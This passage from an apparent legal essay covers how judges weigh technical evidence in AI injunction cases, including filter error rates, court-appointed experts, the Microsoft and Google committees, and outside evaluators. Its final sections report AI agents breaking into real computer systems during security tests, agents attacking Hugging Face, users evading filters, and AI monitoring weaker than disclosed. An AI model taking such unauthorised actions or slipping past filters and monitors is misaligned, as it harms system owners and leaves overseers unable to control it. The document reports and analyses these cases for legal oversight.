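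In a technology tutorial, a familiar part of patent litigation, each side explains to the judge how the technology works before the experts start to disagree. The sides usually use slides and sometimes bring an engineer, and the judge interrupts with basic questions. In an AI case, a useful tutorial would cover what happens between a user's request and the reply, where the filters are applied, what the company records and how often it replaces the model. The judge could ask both sides to agree on a diagram of the system, which would at least show where they disagree. Judges usually treat a tutorial as background and not as evidence, so a party still has to prove any fact that matters.

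Live demonstrations are more persuasive, but they are also more likely to mislead a judge. A chatbot can give different replies to the same request, so one alarming answer proves only that the answer is possible. A plaintiff may have tried 400 prompts to find it, and a company may show only prompts it has rehearsed and knows to be safe. A fairer demonstration would use prompts that both sides agreed on in advance, run each one a hundred times on a stated version of the model, and keep every reply.

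Judges also learn about AI away from the parties. Their law clerks, most of them recent law graduates, research unfamiliar subjects for them. One respondent to Jaitley's survey reported using ChatGPT "to understand the technology" and not for work. That is a sensible way to learn what a chatbot is, but a bad way to decide whether a particular one is dangerous, because the judge might be using a different version from the one in the lawsuit, and neither side could challenge what the judge saw. For this reason, judges may not investigate the facts of a case on their own under the American Bar Association's model code of conduct.

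### The Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence

Federal judges can get general background from a standard reference work, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, distributes printed copies to them. The fourth edition, from 2025, is the first to include guides to computer science and AI. Each guide is between 70 and 80 pages long, judging by the page numbers listed in a review by Bexis, who writes for a blog on drug and medical device law.

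Baker and Hobart (2025), both lawyers, explain in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* how engineers train and test a model, and why even the engineers may be unable to tell what a neural network (the kind of program behind most current AI) is relying on. They write that judges "need to know good questions to ask", such as whether the system is doing the job its makers designed it for, whether the person deciding the case understands its limits and biases, and whether the data used to test it resembles the situation in dispute. An earlier and longer primer, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*, by Baker, Hobart and Matthew Mittelsteadt (2023), covers similar material.

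The guide's most useful warning for injunction cases is that an AI system's accuracy can change over time. A court may need to know how a system performed at the time in dispute as well as in testing before release. Baker and Hobart conclude that one court's ruling on an AI system will often be a weak precedent for the next case, unlike the rulings that settled the use of DNA evidence.

The guide lists five roles for judges: overseeing the exchange of evidence, deciding what to admit, protecting legal rights, deciding whether to use AI in their own work, and explaining it to juries. Designing an order that changes an AI product is not among them. The guide is mostly about AI output as evidence, such as a face-recognition match, so a judge considering an injunction has to adapt its questions. It also dates quickly, as its authors predicted. It mentions GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer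 of 2025, but most of its examples are several years older.

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Computer Science* (2025) covers hardware, software, networks, security and digital evidence, and refers readers to the AI guide for machine learning. Its pages on metadata, the information a computer stores about a file, may help when a judge doubts a company's records. In one contract case, metadata indicated that a key document was created almost a year later than the defendant had claimed, and two days before the court received it. A judge could also use metadata to check whether a company ran a safety test before it released a model or after the plaintiff sued. The guide warns that users can alter metadata.

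### Applying *Daubert* to a filter

Before *Daubert*, federal judges mostly followed *Frye v. United States* (1923) and asked whether specialists in the field generally accepted a method, which let them defer to those specialists. *Daubert* requires judges to examine the method themselves. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended this duty from science to technical and other specialised knowledge, including software engineering. Under *Kumho*, judges also focus on the "task at hand", asking whether a method is reliable for the particular conclusion the expert draws from it. Moreno counted about thirty states that had adopted *Daubert* in whole or part by 2003. California, where Jane Doe sued OpenAI, had kept the older test.

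Judges decide injunctions without a jury, and at a preliminary hearing they can consider evidence that they might exclude at trial. They may therefore use *Daubert* more to decide how much to believe an expert than to exclude one. When Baker and Hobart wrote their guide, they knew of no court that had applied the *Daubert* factors to AI.

Suppose a state sues the maker of an image generator. The company's expert testifies that a new filter "will prevent" the product from undressing people in photographs, so the judge does not need to order the company to switch the feature off.

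The claim is testable, but the judge first has to establish whether the expert tested the filter alone or the whole product with the filter running. Only the second matters to the people in the photographs. A good test needs a large set of forbidden requests, written by people who did not build the filter and who tried to get round it with slang, other languages and edits made in several small steps. It also needs ordinary requests, such as swimwear advertisements and medical illustrations, to show what the filter blocks by mistake.

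There are then two error rates. Say that 30 of 2,000 forbidden requests get through, which is a miss rate of 1.5 per cent, and that the filter wrongly blocks 200 of 10,000 ordinary ones, or 2 per cent. If users make 40,000 forbidden requests a week, about 600 of them will succeed. A persistent user also gets more than one try. If each attempt has an independent 1.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

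1 − 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53

or slightly better than even. A perfect score on a small test does not settle the matter either. If the expert had run only 300 forbidden requests and the filter had caught them all, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, or 400 images a week.

The rates also depend on who makes the requests. Baker and Hobart give the example of the FBI's face-recognition system, which the bureau reported found the right person 86 per cent of the time when a search returned fifty possible matches. At least 49 of those fifty matches are the wrong person. They add that the same system would probably do worse on another country's population. Likewise, a filter that engineers tested on requests from their colleagues may do worse against teenagers who share tricks online.

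Outside review can find faults that an error rate doesn't show. Baker and Hobart describe a Stanford program that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays and did better than doctors. Other researchers found that it sometimes raised its score when it detected that the image came from a portable machine, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. A filter might similarly have learned to recognise the logo of a popular "nudify" app rather than the content of the edited picture, and it would then fail once users cropped the logo out. Baker and Hobart find it hard to imagine a credible review without access to the algorithm, its weights and its data. A company may object that these are trade secrets, but the judge can let named experts examine them under a confidentiality order.

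Another factor Baker and Hobart list, which shorter accounts of *Daubert* leave out, is whether any standards control how people operate the method. For the filter, the judge would want to know who updates it and whether the company retests the filter whenever it changes the underlying model. As for acceptance, engineers generally agree that filters are a reasonable way to reduce unwanted output, but that does not mean they accept this filter for this job.

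On these figures, the judge could accept the expert's evidence that the filter blocks most forbidden requests but reject the word "prevent". This takes arithmetic and some persistence, but the judge doesn't need to know how to write code. How good the filter must be for the company to avoid an order is a legal question that depends partly on the standard of proof.

### Whether generalist judges should do this work

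Critics can make a good case that courts should not order an AI system halted or modified. A judge has a few law clerks and, unlike a well-funded regulator, no engineers. The developer also holds most of the evidence, and its disclosures may be incomplete. Even in ordinary litigation, 44 per cent of the lawyers who received the other side's expert reports told Krafka and colleagues that the reports left out some of the expert's opinions, and 27 per cent said the other side had failed to update them. An outdated report in an AI case may describe a product that no longer exists. Baker and Hobart note that, by some accounts, Google adjusts its search algorithms 500 to 600 times a year. A lawsuit can easily last two or three years.

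The most worrying evidence is the old finding that many judges did not recognise what they failed to understand. The adversarial system is supposed to compensate by having each side point out the flaws in the other's evidence, but it can't if one side lacks the money or access to find them. Judges seldom step in on their own. In the 1998 survey, they questioned the admissibility of expert evidence unprompted in only 3 per cent of cases.

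Defenders of the courts can reply that judges have always worked this way. In the trials that Krafka and colleagues studied, more than 40 per cent of the experts were medical or mental health specialists, and about a quarter of the trials included expert evidence on the design or testing of a product or structure. Judges rather than juries interpret the claims in patents on drugs and microchips alike. Nobody expects them to qualify as surgeons or chip designers first, because they have to resolve only the disputed facts. The account lock in *Doe v. OpenAI*, for example, required no finding about how GPT-4o works.

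Judges also have some power over the other two problems. They can order a developer to disclose its test results, and Baker and Hobart think judges should generally exclude a party's AI evidence if the party refuses to disclose material information about it. Judges can also order the developer to keep a copy of the version in dispute, so that the experts are at least discussing the same model.

The reply is convincing when the disputed fact is narrow. A generalist can decide whether a filter stops 98 per cent of the requests in an agreed test, given two competent experts and a few days of hearings. If the question is whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers, the judge has to settle what counts as harm, how often it happens, how much of it the chatbot causes and whether next month's version will behave the same way. Each of those questions may need a different expert, and the experts may not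 know the answers to some of them. The judge can ask the plaintiff to name the particular behaviour that has to stop, and hear evidence on that.

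## Court-appointed experts, special masters and technical committees

A judge who can't choose between the parties' experts, or trusts neither, can bring in a specialist whom neither side hired. American courts have four ways to do this, which differ mainly in whether the parties can challenge what the specialist tells the judge.

| Role | What the specialist may do | Who questions them | Who pays | How their work is reviewed |
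|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert under Evidence Rule 706 | Investigate a question and give evidence on it | Both sides, before and during the trial | The parties, in shares the judge sets | The judge weighs it with the other evidence |
| Technical adviser | Explain the evidence to the judge in private | Usually nobody | Usually the parties | Hardly at all, unless the judge discloses the advice |
| Special master under Civil Rule 53 | Manage disclosure, supervise compliance and, in unusual cases, recommend findings | The parties argue before the master and can object afterwards | Usually the parties | The judge decides disputed facts and law afresh |
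| Technical committee | Inspect the company, handle complaints and advise whoever enforces the judgment | Depends on the judgment | Usually the defendant | The defendant can take objections to the judge |

Under Rule 706, a judge can appoint an expert with or without a request from a party. The expert must tell the parties their findings, and either side can question the expert under oath. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in whatever proportion the judge directs.

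No rule covers technical advisers, so judges rely on their general power to get the help they need. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), an appeals court described the adviser as a sounding board who helps the judge learn the jargon and think through the technical problems. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) notes that the court saw no right to cross-examine an adviser, because an adviser gives no evidence. The court did recommend putting a job description on the record and having the adviser swear at the end to having kept to it. The judge in the Napster music-sharing case used an adviser. The arrangement is quick, but risky in an AI case. If an adviser wrongly tells the judge in private that users can easily get round a filter, the engineer who could correct the mistake may never hear of it.

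A judge may appoint a special master to do part of the court's work. According to ACAM's *Rule 53. Masters*, a judge may do this for tasks the parties agree to, or for matters before and after trial that no available judge could handle effectively and in time. In a trial without a jury, a master can normally recommend findings of fact only if there is an exceptional condition or a difficult calculation. If a party objects to a master's findings, the judge must decide the point afresh unless the parties have agreed otherwise, according to OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 53*.

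In Germany and the Netherlands, a court-appointed expert is the usual source of technical evidence in a full trial. A German judge chooses the expert and frames the questions. The parties can object to a biased expert and question the expert at a hearing. The court treats a report from a party's own specialist as part of that party's argument. Dutch experts must let both sides comment before finishing a report. In both countries, a party usually advances the fee and the loser generally bears it in the end. The German system helps less in an emergency, because judges in urgent proceedings consider only evidence that is immediately available.

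### Why judges seldom appoint an expert

Cecil and Willging, researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, began their study after a member of the Center's board asked why judges so rarely used Rule 706. They sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal district judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 of them, or 20 per cent, had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and just over half of those had done so once. Cecil and Willging estimated that the 86 judges had made about 225 appointments.

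Later evidence suggests little has changed. The share was about a quarter in Krafka's 1998 survey. Sidak (2013), who had recently served as Judge Posner's appointed expert on damages, still described the practice as rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*. Bankruptcy courts may be an exception, since *Chapter 5 Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706* reports increasing use there.

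Of the judges who answered the question, 87 per cent thought an appointed expert could help in at least some cases. Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were nevertheless so rare, and many gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
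| Difficulty getting the expert paid | 14 |
| Judges notice the need too late | 13 |
| Judges don't know the procedure | 11 |

The most common reason for not appointing an expert is less persuasive in AI cases, where the dispute will often be about technology that is new to the judge. One judge in the study had appointed an expert because "I didn't know anything about computer software". A bigger problem is that some judges realized they needed help only on the eve of trial, and a judge hearing a request for a preliminary injunction may have only a few weeks. The parties are unlikely to suggest an expert sooner, since the judge was the first to suggest one in 54 of 61 cases.

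Respect for the adversarial system is a good reason not to appoint an expert if both sides can test the product. In one case in the study, they couldn't. The plaintiffs wanted to stop the construction of a school for disabled children because, they said, the site lay on an earthquake fault. Leading experts on both sides contradicted each other, and the judge thought they had become advocates. He could have ruled that the plaintiffs had failed to prove their case, but the defendants had denied them access to the kind of testing that might have proved it. After the trial he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The judge ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and he refused to block the school. A plaintiff who can use only the public version of a chatbot is in much the same position as those plaintiffs.

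Cecil and Willging found that an appointed expert's evidence strongly influenced the result, and one judge told them that appointing an expert decides the case. More than half of the judges had spoken with their expert without the parties present, although many of them had discussed only practical matters such as dates. One judge kept a record of every conversation and told the parties exactly what was said. Sharing such a record seems the least a court should do when only one side's engineers understand the model in dispute.

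### Microsoft, Internet Explorer and the special master

The best-known attempt to bring a specialist into a software case went badly. In 1994 Microsoft settled an antitrust case with a consent order, a court order whose terms the parties negotiate. Microsoft could not make computer manufacturers license another product to get Windows, but it could still develop "integrated products". It then supplied its web browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95 and forbade manufacturers to remove it. In 1997 the Justice Department asked Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson to hold Microsoft in contempt.

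Jackson found the consent order too ambiguous for that. In December he instead issued a preliminary injunction that stopped Microsoft from licensing Windows on condition that manufacturers install its browser. He also appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, as special master to supervise the exchange of evidence and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law.

*United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1998) describes an injunction that was supposed to let manufacturers refuse Microsoft's browser, but was issued without an agreed definition of the browser. Judge Jackson's reasons referred to the software code that Microsoft sold separately as Internet Explorer. Microsoft replied that Windows would not work without that code, a claim the government called "greatly overblown". The two sides eventually agreed that Microsoft would comply if it let manufacturers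 either run the uninstall program or remove the browser's icon and mark one file as hidden. The code stayed on the computer, where other parts of Windows used it, and four lines of programming could restore the browser.

Microsoft also attacked the choice of Lessig. Microsoft (1997) quoted his writings to argue that the parties should be able to examine candidates for bias before a judge appoints one. It also relied on three emails he had sent to Netscape, its main rival in browsers, according to Stanford University's *Microsoft Appeals Decision to Keep Special Master*. Lessig declined to step down, and Jackson refused to remove him. The U.S. Department of Justice defended the appointment, arguing that the job needed a lawyer who knew technology and that a purely technical expert would be no use in supervising fast-moving disclosure. The appeals court halted Lessig's work on February 2, 1998,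 while it considered the matter (Microsoft, 1998).

In June the court set aside both the injunction and the appointment. Judge Stephen Williams held that Microsoft had not received proper notice of a preliminary injunction. Microsoft had come to court to fight a contempt charge, which it could defeat by showing that the consent order was unclear. Nobody had offered evidence of irreparable harm, and the government conceded this at the appeal hearing.

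Williams also thought Jackson had probably misread the consent order. He interpreted "integrated" to mean that the combination gave users some advantage they couldn't get by buying the parts and putting them together themselves. Microsoft needed only a plausible claim to such an advantage, and a judge was not to ask whether the design was better overall. "Courts are ill equipped to evaluate the benefits of high-tech product design," Williams wrote. He also worried that a mistake would do serious harm.

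Judge Patricia Wald disagreed with this part of the decision. She did not want judges routinely involved in product design, but she objected to "judicial abdication in the face of complexity". She thought a court could use sworn statements, consumer surveys and experts, including its own, to work out whether the benefits of combining two products were minimal, significant or great. The stronger the evidence that customers wanted the two products separately, the larger the benefits she would have required Microsoft to show. Williams replied that the benefits and the evidence of separate demand could not be measured on the same scale.

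An AI company resisting an injunction will probably quote Williams. His remark is broader than the case required. He was interpreting a settlement on a limited record, and he said that fuller evidence might change the factual conclusion. In 2001, seven judges of the same appeals court, with the record of a long trial, upheld a finding that Microsoft had broken antitrust law partly by mixing browser code with Windows code. Wald seems to have been right that judges can handle such questions if they have enough evidence. Williams's warning has more force at the preliminary stage, or when a judge must compare very different kinds of benefits and harms.

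The part of the decision about Lessig has held up better. Jackson had asked him to propose answers to the central question in the case, and Williams held that this made him a substitute judge. The complexity of the case did not justify this, because complex cases have even more need of an experienced trial judge. For technical help, Williams preferred a Rule 706 expert, whom both sides could cross-examine. At the time, Rule 53 also required judges to accept a master's findings in a non-jury case unless they were clearly wrong. The modern rule gives the parties more protection, but it still treats having a master recommend findings at trial as an exception. In an AI case, a master could sensibly decide which chat logs a company has to produce, but the judge should decide whether the chatbot is dangerous.

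### The technical committee that followed

The Justice Department brought a new and broader case against Microsoft in 1998. It ended in a November 2002 judgment, approved by Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, that created a technical committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and, under a confidentiality agreement, had to give it access to source code, the text programmers write to make software.

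Much of the committee's work concerned the methods that Windows computers use to communicate with Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had to license these methods to competitors and describe them well enough for the competitors' software to work. The committee's engineers checked the descriptions by trying to build software from them. They found so many faults that Microsoft had to start much of the documentation again, and Kollar-Kotelly extended parts of the judgment past their original end date of 2007. The judgment expired in May 2011.

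Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust*, judge the committee a success and attribute this to its presence at Microsoft, staff interviews, access to source code and its own testing. The paper's contributors include people from DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which have a commercial interest in strict supervision of Google. But the explanation is plausible, because an outsider who had only read the documentation would have missed faults that appeared once engineers tried to use it. The committee could not make Microsoft fix these faults quickly, and in the same period a company that updates its AI model every few weeks would have replaced the model many times.

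### The Google search committee

Judge Amit Mehta used a similar design after finding in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in internet search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to share some data and search results with competitors and restricts the deals it makes to distribute its AI products. The judgment lasts six years and sets up a committee of five experts in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security.

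The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two by majority vote. Nobody who worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months may join, nor may anyone a party hired as an expert in the case. Members can't work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards, unless the court allows it.

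On reasonable notice, the committee's members can interview Google's staff, copy documents, visit premises and use any system that staff can use. They can "study, interrogate, and interact with" the source code and algorithms once they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Google pays for all this, including any staff and consultants the committee hires, and violates the judgment if it does not pay promptly. Members may not make public statements about their work.

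The committee is independent of Google but not of the plaintiffs, who receive its reports and must approve its hiring. Courthouse News reported that Mehta regarded it as an "instrument" to help the Justice Department enforce the judgment. This can work when the plaintiffs are governments, but a committee supervising an AI company after a private lawsuit would have to report to the judge, because an injured user should not direct inspections of a company's source code for six years.

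The 2002 Microsoft judgment kept the technical committee's findings out of enforcement proceedings. But the Google judgment allows the plaintiffs to use the committee's reports against the company, and nobody can make a committee member testify. Google could therefore face a damaging report without being able to cross-examine the members who wrote it. In an AI case, the judge could avoid this by having a Rule 706 expert repeat the disputed test and answer questions about it.

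Setting up the committee has been slow. Mehta appointed Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd on January 21, 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). They could not begin until March 30 because negotiations over their contracts, confidentiality and legal protection took more than two months. By May 4, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the committee had created a legal entity, hired a financial controller and received its first money from Google, but it still had no signed agreement on access to source code. It had also asked on April 2 to interview a Google employee who knew about security standards, and a month later Google had not named one.

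Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays* mentions reports that Google had haggled over the technical committee members' pay and suggested part-time work. But Google did not ask the court to suspend the committee when it sought to suspend other parts of the judgment. The two remaining members, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and the technology executive CJ Saretto, joined later, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

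The next dispute was over the confidential information that competitors give the committee. Google wanted to see everything the committee had considered before making a recommendation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's May 29 *Order* (2026), Mehta limited Google to the material the committee had relied on to support its main points, because he feared that competitors would otherwise hold back. Google can ask for more and can object to any recommendation, and he thought this was all the process it was due after losing the case. May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*, reported that in June Mehta thought Google should have additional information about the committee. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accuses the government of proposing measures that go beyond what Mehta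 ordered.

Mehta had expected the preparations to take a year, but a full committee is too slow for any AI order that has to work within weeks. A judge who must act that quickly would do better to appoint one expert, with a standard confidentiality agreement and a single question to answer.

### What an expert would need to see at an AI company

The access an expert needs depends on the question the expert has to answer. An expert checking whether a chatbot still encourages delusions can learn a good deal by talking to it. The expert would need more access to find out how often the chatbot does this in real use, or whether the company could have prevented it.

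| Access | What the expert could find out | How to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version of the product, with its filters on and off | How often it misbehaves, and how much the filters help | Use the company's servers and record every session |
| A sample of users' conversations | Whether the tests resemble real use | Remove names and read the sample on the company's premises |
| Internal tests and incident reports | What the company already knew, and which tests it left out | Confidentiality order |
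| Engineers and safety staff | Which changes are feasible and how long they take | Interview them without their managers |
| Model weights | Whether the model has abilities or habits that ordinary testing misses | Run experiments on the company's machines and allow no copies |

Experts seldom need to take a copy of the model's weights off-site. They can train the model further on the company's systems to check for hidden abilities. They can also confirm that they tested the version users get by comparing the two sets of files' digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the files. A judge should be wary of ordering a copy for an expert's office, because a theft would be as irreversible as a public release.

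Chat logs are the harder problem, since they contain other users' private information. An expert can reduce the intrusion by reading only a random sample and leaving the rest undisclosed. Suppose a chatbot has 200 million conversations a month, and an expert reads 10,000 of them and finds 12 in which it encouraged a delusion. The estimated rate is 0.12 per cent, or about 240,000 conversations a month. With so few examples, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 120,000 to 420,000, but a judge could conclude even from the lower figure that the problem is not confined to the plaintiff.

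The expert will also need a security plan, as Google's committee does. The plan should specify who may see what, where, and what they may write down. Judges in patent cases already let experts inspect source code on an isolated computer and print only a limited number of pages. The same arrangement would suit an AI company's code and test results, but not experiments on a large model, which need many specialised machines and someone from the company to keep them running.

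### What outside evaluators already get

AI companies have begun to give outsiders some of this access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

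In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements weaken the argument that no outsider could safely work inside a frontier AI company, and they give a judge a starting point for the terms of an order. But they depend on the company's consent, and the company helps decide what the evaluators examine. A court expert must be able to examine anything relevant to the disputed question, including tests the company would rather leave out.

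Redaction is the clearest reason for different terms. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A judge who read only the public review would have missed the details behind that opinion. In a lawsuit, the expert should give the judge a complete report, and the company can then ask the judge to keep parts of it from the public. The plaintiff's lawyers and experts also need to see the sensitive parts under a confidentiality order, or they can't challenge them. Delay matters too, because a company could also keep information from the judge by postponing the report until after the hearing.

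### Finding someone able and independent

The people best qualified to examine frontier models have often worked at a company that makes them, and may still own shares, have friends there or hope to return. University researchers may depend on the same companies for money or computing power. METR knows Anthropic's systems unusually well, but a plaintiff suing Anthropic could reasonably object if the court appointed one of the six people with a place inside the company. METR's agreement with OpenAI also makes it an awkward choice in a case against OpenAI.

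The rules for Google's committee are a useful model, with some changes. Six months away from the industry before appointment is short for a candidate who holds shares whose value depends on the case, so a judge should ask about shareholdings separately. The ban on working for Google or a competitor for a year after serving may be too strict for AI researchers, who would give up most of the jobs in their field. A judge could shorten the ban for an expert who spends three weeks on one test and keep it at a year for a committee member who serves for years.

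Arranging payment is difficult in a private case. Microsoft and Google had lost or settled before they had to fund a committee, but a defendant at the preliminary stage has not yet been found liable. Under Rule 706, a judge can still order the richer party to pay most of the cost in advance and reallocate it later. Cecil and Willging found that problems with payment often kept judges from appointing an expert, especially when one party was poor.

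Judges in their study had little trouble finding experts, largely because they used personal and professional contacts. That is a poor method for AI cases, because a judge is unlikely to know anyone suitable and may not recognise a conflict of interest. The judge could instead ask each side for three names and require every candidate to disclose employers, grants, shares and public statements about the company. Microsoft wanted the chance to make such checks before Jackson appointed Lessig.

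## The evidence and the standard of proof

A good expert report can still fall short of what the law requires. A plaintiff has to prove more for some orders than for others, depending on the stage of the case and on whether the order would require the company to change something or only to refrain from doing something.

### What the plaintiff must show at each stage

A plaintiff who wants a TRO without notice needs specific sworn facts about an injury that will happen before the company can respond. For a preliminary injunction, *Winter* requires a "clear showing". At trial, the plaintiff must show that the facts are more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence) and then meet the *eBay* test.

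"Clear showing" and "more likely than not" apply to different decisions, although the first sounds stricter. Before trial, the judge decides whether the plaintiff has clearly shown that they deserve an unusual remedy, based on evidence that nobody has fully tested. The judge only has to find that the plaintiff will probably prove that a chatbot harmed someone. After trial, when both sides have had a proper chance to challenge the evidence, the judge decides whether the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm.

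The burden is heavier for a mandatory order. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), an actress had appeared for five seconds in a film that its producer turned into an anti-Islamic video by dubbing over her lines. She received death threats and asked a federal court to make Google take the video off YouTube, arguing that she owned the copyright in her performance. The trial judge refused. Three appeal judges then ordered Google to remove the video, but a larger panel of the same court lifted their order more than a year later. A mandatory injunction required her to show that the law and the facts clearly favoured her, and her copyright claim was doubtful. The judges took the threats seriously, but even strong evidence of harm was not enough when the legal claim was weak.

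A parent who wants a company to retrain its chatbot would face the same burden in that court. The company will therefore argue that an order requiring almost any product change is mandatory, and the parent's lawyer will describe the same change as an order to stop doing harm.

### Why judges accept weaker evidence early

In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court said that judges customarily grant preliminary injunctions on evidence "less complete than in a trial". A deaf student had won an injunction making the university pay for a sign-language interpreter, and he graduated before the Supreme Court ruled. The justices sent the case back for a trial on who should bear the cost, because the injunction had not settled that question.

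Appeals courts also let judges consider hearsay at this stage. Hearsay is a statement made outside court by someone who isn't there to answer questions about it. A lawyer can attach an email or a screenshot to a declaration, as Jane Doe's lawyer did in her case against OpenAI. Judges allow this because the plaintiff may not have time to find better evidence, and because a mistake should be temporary. The defendant can recover its losses from the bond, and the judge can change the order when more facts are available.

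The reasons for acting on untested evidence are much weaker when the order is drastic. If a company deletes a model's weights, the court cannot restore them when later evidence shows the order was wrong. If a judge withdraws a model that thousands of businesses use, the applicant's bond protects the company but not its customers. A screenshot may be enough to justify locking one account for three weeks, but taking the whole product offline on the same evidence risks far more harm.

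Federal judges can avoid this problem by combining the preliminary hearing with the trial, as Rule 65(a)(2) allows, and by ordering the company to hand over its records early. A judge could issue a narrow order now, such as one that switches off a single feature for children, and hold a trial on the wider request in three months.

### The records that could prove harm

Most of the useful evidence about an AI product is in the company's own records, including system cards and risk reports. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. A risk report is a longer document in which a developer argues that the dangers from its models are acceptable.

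| Record | What it can prove | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident log | When the company learned of a failure and what it did next | The company | It counts only the failures that somebody noticed |
| Conversation records | What a user asked and what the product replied | The company, and sometimes the user | One side can pick out the worst or best exchanges |
| Evaluation | How often one version failed under set conditions | The company, an outside tester or a party's expert | Real users may behave differently |
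| System card | What the developer had tested and disclosed at release | The public | It may describe a version that has since changed |
| Risk report | The developer's reasons for accepting a risk, and the weaknesses it admits | The public, though often with parts removed | It is an argument, and rests on data the reader can't see |
| Version history | Which model and filters the company was running on a given day | The company | A filter on the list may not have been working |

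At trial, a plaintiff can use a company's own statements against it, including an admission in a risk report. But if the company wants to rely on the reassuring parts of the same report, it will usually have to call a witness who can explain them and face cross-examination. Before trial, the judge can read the report without hearing from a witness, but should remember that nobody has yet questioned its writers.

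A company can miss incidents when it searches its own logs, even if it is trying to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, or records of model sessions, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit tester. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had truthfully sworn in July that it knew of only three incidents, it would have given the court the wrong number.

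Outsiders face the same difficulty with less control over the data. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises how Greenblatt and colleagues, from Redwood Research and METR, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigators used AI agents to help read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, but these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. They made some major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. An expert who tells a court that they found no sign of something in the logs should therefore say which logs were read, how complete they were, and whether a person or a program read them.

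Version histories can also mislead a court, because they can accurately list a filter as installed when it was not working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that sorts or flags content. A judge who wanted to know whether a filter was protecting users on the day of an injury would need test results or blocked requests from around that day.

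A system card may contain a section by an outside evaluator, which looks more independent than it is. METR (2026) contributed a summary to the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's models. Its assessment of the model's ability to do AI research relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran a few tests itself, with access to the model over ten business days. It wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed all of this, but a lawyer who called the summary independent proof would be exaggerating.

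### What an outside review can and cannot verify

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a good test of how far a court could rely on such work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

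Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight", and it was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the evidence was accurate. Anthropic had the power to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR changed only some wording and a point of methodology after hearing Anthropic's comments. A court would still want to know about that power before it gave the review much weight.

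More access to evidence helps, but it doesn't settle every question. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Even with access, the evaluators could plausibly interpret much of that evidence in several ways. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

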